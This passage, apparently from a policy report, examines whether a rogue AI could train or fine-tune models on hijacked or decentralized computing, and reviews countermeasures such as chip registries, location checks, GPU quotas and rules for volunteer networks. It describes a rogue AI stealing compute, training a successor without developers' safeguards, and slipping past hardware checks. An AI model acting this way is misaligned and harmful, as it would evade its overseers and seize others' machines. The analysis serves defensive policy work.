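Suppose a rogue AI has the 6,500 machines that would match Covenant-72B in 100 days. It would need an s of about 12 to match Kimi K2.5, meaning that it would have to get 12 times as much out of each FLOP as Moonshot did. It would need an s of about 20 to match Kimi K3, under the assumption about text made above. If methods improve threefold a year, the AI's methods would have to be 2.3 years ahead of Moonshot's in the first case and 2.7 years ahead in the second, and Moonshot is one of the most efficient developers in the world.

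A very capable AI might achieve that, and the comparison between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 suggests that developers can differ in efficiency by a factor of ten or more. But Moonshot is the more efficient of the two developers, so matching it would be harder than matching xAI. Researchers also usually find better methods by running many experiments, and a rogue AI would have to run them on the machines it needs for training. An s below 1 is at least as likely, and Consilience 40B shows how badly a large run can turn out.

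### If it wanted something no release offers

The break-even condition compares general ability, but a rogue AI might want a specialized model, which can be useful with far less computation. A US executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Under the table's assumptions, 10²³ FLOP would take about 1,400 machines. The lower threshold shows that the government wanted to know about such models, but it doesn't prove that they would be dangerous.

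A rogue AI might also want a successor that shares its objectives and lacks the habits and safeguards that developers train into downloadable models. Training from scratch would give it full control over the training text but not over the model's behavior, so it could have the same trouble controlling its successor that its developers had controlling it. Changing an existing model's behavior usually takes much less compute, and the rogue AI could test the result after days instead of months.

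### If it started from a downloaded model

The most plausible exception is a rogue AI that continues training an open model, because the model's developer has already done most of the computation. Further training helps much more with particular skills than with general ability.

In general ability, a self-trained model still has to beat the next open release. If the effective computation behind the best open model doubles in 100 days, a rogue AI that continues training the current model has to add about as much computation as that model originally took. Starting from an existing model would save little, and the rogue AI would have to hold a very large model in memory. Ordinary training of Kimi K3 would need about 45 terabytes of memory for a single replica, or 1,900 cards with 24 gigabytes each.

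Improving a model in a narrow area takes much less compute than pretraining one. The reinforcement learning run on Macs used at most 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for its training step, which one average Pluralis-8B node could perform in about 20 days if it had enough memory. After pretraining Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues used 14.8 billion tokens to turn it into a chatbot. This took about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, little more than one percent of the compute used for pretraining. The treaty proposal that Rahman examines would limit fine-tuning to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for pretraining.

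The rogue AI could also repeat this kind of training on each new open model, so that it benefits from other developers' progress instead of competing with it. The gains might not last, because the next release may already have the skill. They might also be small, as they were for INTELLECT-2.

### Training or running copies?

Beating the best downloadable model is still not enough to make training worthwhile, because the same machines could run copies of an existing model instead. About 2,170 of the 6,500 machines in the first row of the table are available at any moment. Each has at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, enough to run a copy of QwQ-32B with its weights rounded to 4 bits. The rogue AI can therefore spend 100 days training a model about as good as one from 2023, or run more than 2,000 copies of a much newer reasoning model from the first day.

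If training takes up all the machines for 100 days, the rogue AI loses 100 days of work. If a better open model appears 100 days after the run ends, the self-trained model has only those 100 days to make up the loss, so each copy would have to get twice as much done as a copy of the model it replaced. If no better open model appeared for a year, each copy would need to get only 27 percent more done.

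Rahman notes that developers can also get the effect of a larger training run by using more computation each time they run the model, for instance by letting it reason for longer. A rogue AI could do this immediately with a downloaded model.

A small training job could be worthwhile. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 14.8 billion tokens would take about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Twenty-two of the machines have enough graphics memory for the weights and optimizer data, and at 30 percent efficiency they would finish in about two months if they stayed online. The job would use 0.6 percent of the work the 2,170 machines could do in 100 days, so it would more than make up for that lost work if it made the copies even one percent more productive for the next 100 days.

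## Which countermeasures would work?

Lawmakers designed most controls on AI training for companies with large datacenters. These rules would miss both the small training jobs that might be worthwhile for a rogue AI and longer runs on scattered machines.

These controls belong to compute governance, which regulates AI through the computing power it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that this approach is appealing because authorities can detect large clusters, restrict who gets advanced chips, and measure training in FLOP. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 regulates developers who use more than 10²⁶. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, also required reports on clusters above a threshold that we calculate to be about 100,000 H100s.

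Even Covenant-72B's training compute was only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. These rules also rely on developers to report their own figures, which a rogue AI would not do, and Ansari found no independent technical check on those figures in the EU, the US or the UK.

Scattered training also makes rules on human developers harder to enforce. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn of "compute structuring," in which a developer splits one run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees all of it. Authorities would also have no single building to find or shut down. The paper uses "decentralized" only for runs with no central coordinator, which are the hardest to stop. A rogue AI would probably coordinate its own run on stolen machines, so defenders could look for the machines it used for coordination.

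### Chips bought for the purpose

Rahman reviewed countermeasures against a developer who buys chips and hides them from a regulator. The table gives his ratings for developers that are not governments. The last column gives our assessment for a different case, where an intruder uses a chip that stays where its owner installed it.

| Measure | Effect on non-state developers | Burden on others | Would it reveal a hijacked chip? |
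|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Low | No |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Very low | Only if people help the AI |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Low | No |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Low | Only if inspectors check what the chips are running |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Medium | Perhaps in homes |
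| Bandwidth caps | High | Extreme | No, though they would slow the training |

A registry records who owns each chip and when it changes hands. It suits this problem because scattered training is inefficient, so a developer has to buy more chips and hide more purchases. Rahman estimates that adding a memory limit would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵-FLOP run by about half, without affecting ordinary research workstations.

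Whistleblower programs could expose decentralized training because hundreds of sites need staff to buy, install and repair the hardware, and any of those staff could report the operation. There is evidence that rewards work in finance, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and has recovered billions of dollars through its program. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer the same percentages for reports of illegal chip exports. The US Senate has passed the bill and sent it to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

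The Senate bill does not cover unauthorized training, but Rahman proposes a parallel program that would. It could help against a rogue AI that hires people or buys hardware through a company, but an AI that only hijacks machines would have no staff to inform on it. The bill funds its rewards from fines, and a rogue AI may leave nobody to fine, so Rahman's program would need another source of money.

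### A chip that has not moved

A chip registry would not help defenders detect a hijacked chip, because the chip would still be listed under its innocent owner. It could help them contact that owner once they found the intrusion.

Location checks have the same weakness. In the version Rahman describes, a trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. This can expose a smuggled chip, which may be too far from its registered location to reply in time, but a hijacked chip is still in its owner's rack and passes every check. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes chips that stop working unless they keep proving their location, which a hijacked chip could do indefinitely.

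Expiring licenses would not reveal a hijacking either. The chip runs only while its license is valid, but the owner still needs the chip and so renews the license, which keeps the chip running for the intruder too. The license would cut off the intruder only if someone already knew about the hijacking and refused to renew the license, and that would also cut off the owner.

Two other hardware proposals look more useful. One gives each chip a usage allowance that shrinks with every computation, so an owner whose allowance ran out early would have reason to investigate. Ansari cites an estimate that such metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The other proposal lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of chips. Rahman thinks this would block DiLoCo between sites, but DiLoCo needs so little bandwidth that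 the speed limit for chips outside the group would have to be very low, which could also stop legitimate companies from training across datacenters.

Legislation is moving fastest on locating chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to locate exported AI chips but would not let anyone disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). By November 2026, the bill was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Lawmakers were still circulating revised language that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

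Whether chipmakers could meet the bill's requirements is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association called them untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them. According to Infobae, they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Foster plans to propose chip licensing in 2027.

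Nvidia says it will require some overseas AI cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia originally presented it as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance. Performance monitoring is more relevant to hijacking than the location check, because an owner might notice that chips are under heavy load when no job is scheduled.

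A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 comes closer to what is needed because it considers who uses a chip as well as where the chip is. Suppliers need a license if they know their chips will go to a datacenter that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. We calculate that the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. It applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers," according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so splitting the work among connected sites does not avoid the rule.

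This shows that regulators can write rules for scattered computing. But the rule concerns a datacenter's known customers, and the known customer of a hijacked account is its rightful owner. The rule also burdens legitimate businesses. Suppliers have to ask datacenters about their customers, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that companies already providing such access have 90 days to get a license or stop.

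### Stolen accounts and exposed servers

Ordinary security measures look more promising than chip controls for preventing the theft of computing power. The evidence comes from individual cases, which can show where a measure would have applied but not how many thefts it would prevent.

Securing AI servers should come first, because an intruder who takes over a running cluster can use its chips without requesting any from a cloud provider. Warnings alone have not been enough, as the ShadowRay campaign was still taking over clusters in November 2025, 20 months after researchers published their first investigation of it. Software makers could ship their programs closed to the public internet and require a login by default. Setup would take legitimate users somewhat longer, but the added security seems worth it. Providers could also scan for exposed servers and contact the owners, though the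 servers would stay exposed if the owners ignored the message.

Low default GPU quotas limit how much computing power an attacker can get from each hijacked account. If each account could run only eight H100s and the theft lasted a month, matching the computation used to train Covenant-72B would take 58 accounts, before counting any efficiency lost by spreading the work across them. Many providers already set such limits, so the main weakness is the process for raising them. Charles Parks persuaded two providers to give him more capacity. To guard against hijacked accounts, a provider could confirm large requests with a known contact at the customer's company instead of whoever is logged in. This would make startups and researchers wait longer for chips, so the extra check should apply mainly to requests that are unusual for the account.

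Identity checks are meant to stop a rogue AI from opening its own accounts. Providers would verify the customer's identity, the people behind a company and the purpose of the work. The revoked executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies, and Ansari considers broader checks feasible in the near term. But the checks wouldn't stop a rogue AI from hijacking the account of a customer who has already passed them. They also may not prevent frauds like Parks's, which depended more on unpaid bills than on a false identity. Checks would also make it harder for legitimate customers to rent computing anonymously.

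A related proposal, from Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, would be more useful against hijacking. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data, and raise a warning well before the total reached a regulatory threshold. To catch stolen accounts, they would need to base the warning on the account's usual spending instead, because any regulatory threshold would be far too high.

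Faster reporting could deny a rogue AI more computing than any of these checks. In our earlier example of a fraud on Parks's scale, stopping the 100 H100s after a week instead of eight months would have cut their computation from 175 percent of the amount used to train Covenant-72B to 5 percent. In the Mykolaiv case, a year passed between the provider's report to Europol and the arrest. Transformer suggests that governments help cloud companies share information about customers who split a training run among several providers. Companies could use the same channel to warn each other about hijacked accounts. Sharing this information would reduce customers' privacy, and most alarms about secret training would be false, so a provider should call a business before shutting down its servers.

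Once defenders find several parts of a training run, they should take them down together. Rahman argues, in discussing inspections, that newer training methods tolerate the loss of individual sites, so removing them one at a time might only warn the operator. Defenders would aim to disable the coordinating machines and seize the stored checkpoints at the same moment. Police in several countries have acted together to take down botnets, but those cases don't show that they could find every copy of a model.

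Acting before training finishes would be much better. Barnett cites a RAND report on last resorts against an AI that had already spread widely, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. These might fail, and either would do enormous harm to everyone.

### Rules for volunteer networks

Volunteers can switch off their own machines, so they mainly need to know who is asking for their help. A rule could require organizers to name a person or company legally responsible for the run, and a hosting service or other outsider could verify that information. A rogue AI would then need a human front, who might refuse, make a mistake or report the AI. The rule would put off some honest developers who prefer pseudonyms, so it might apply only to runs above a certain size.

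None of the laws described above specifically covers people who coordinate volunteers, though the coordinator of a large enough run might count as its developer under the EU's rules. Disclosure could begin as a condition for joining a network or using a hosting service. Bitcoin shows that some contributors would not insist on it.

Someone must also be able to refuse or halt a training run. In current projects the organizers have that power, which doesn't help if the organizer is a rogue AI. A better design would give that power to an independent group, whose approval the contributors' software would need every few days to keep running. Anyone could remove this check from open software, but contributors would have to knowingly install the modified version.

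Many decentralized projects exist to avoid this kind of control. Kryś and colleagues, like Long, see shared networks as a possible check on concentrated power, and add that they could train on private data that never leaves its owner. An approval group could abuse its power or give in to political pressure. Publishing its decisions and limiting its role to large runs would reduce that risk, but giving anyone the power to stop the network would still conflict with the aim of building one that nobody can control.

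### How serious is the gap?

Rahman and Barnett, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, see decentralized training as a serious threat to governance. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could use it to exceed every existing or proposed training threshold, and that the gap is growing. Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody will know in advance when it will be too late to restrain AI. Some developers agree that decentralized training undermines governance but welcome this. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes its goal as attacking the concentration of computing power that governance relies on.

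The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough datacenters to train a frontier model, even across many sites, so governments have few companies to monitor. Kryś and colleagues add that large companies can adopt any improvement in decentralized training and will probably stay ahead. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models lag far behind and defenses improve.

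The two sides are partly answering different questions. Heim and Pilz ask whether anyone could secretly train a model at the frontier, which keeps advancing. Barnett asks when a model with a fixed level of dangerous ability will need so little computation that someone could train it in secret. He cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls between threefold and 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The largest cloud thefts on record would have paid for at most about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth as much. The computation needed would fall to that level in a little over four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate.

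The skeptics have the better case while companies keep releasing strong models, because training on stolen hardware is a poor way for a rogue AI to get one. Barnett's argument becomes much stronger if governments restrict frontier training, since a rogue AI would then have time to catch up. Chip tracking would help enforce those restrictions on companies, but it would miss hijacked machines. Securing servers and stopping cloud theft sooner would help in either case, and owners have reason to do both regardless of the threat from rogue AI.
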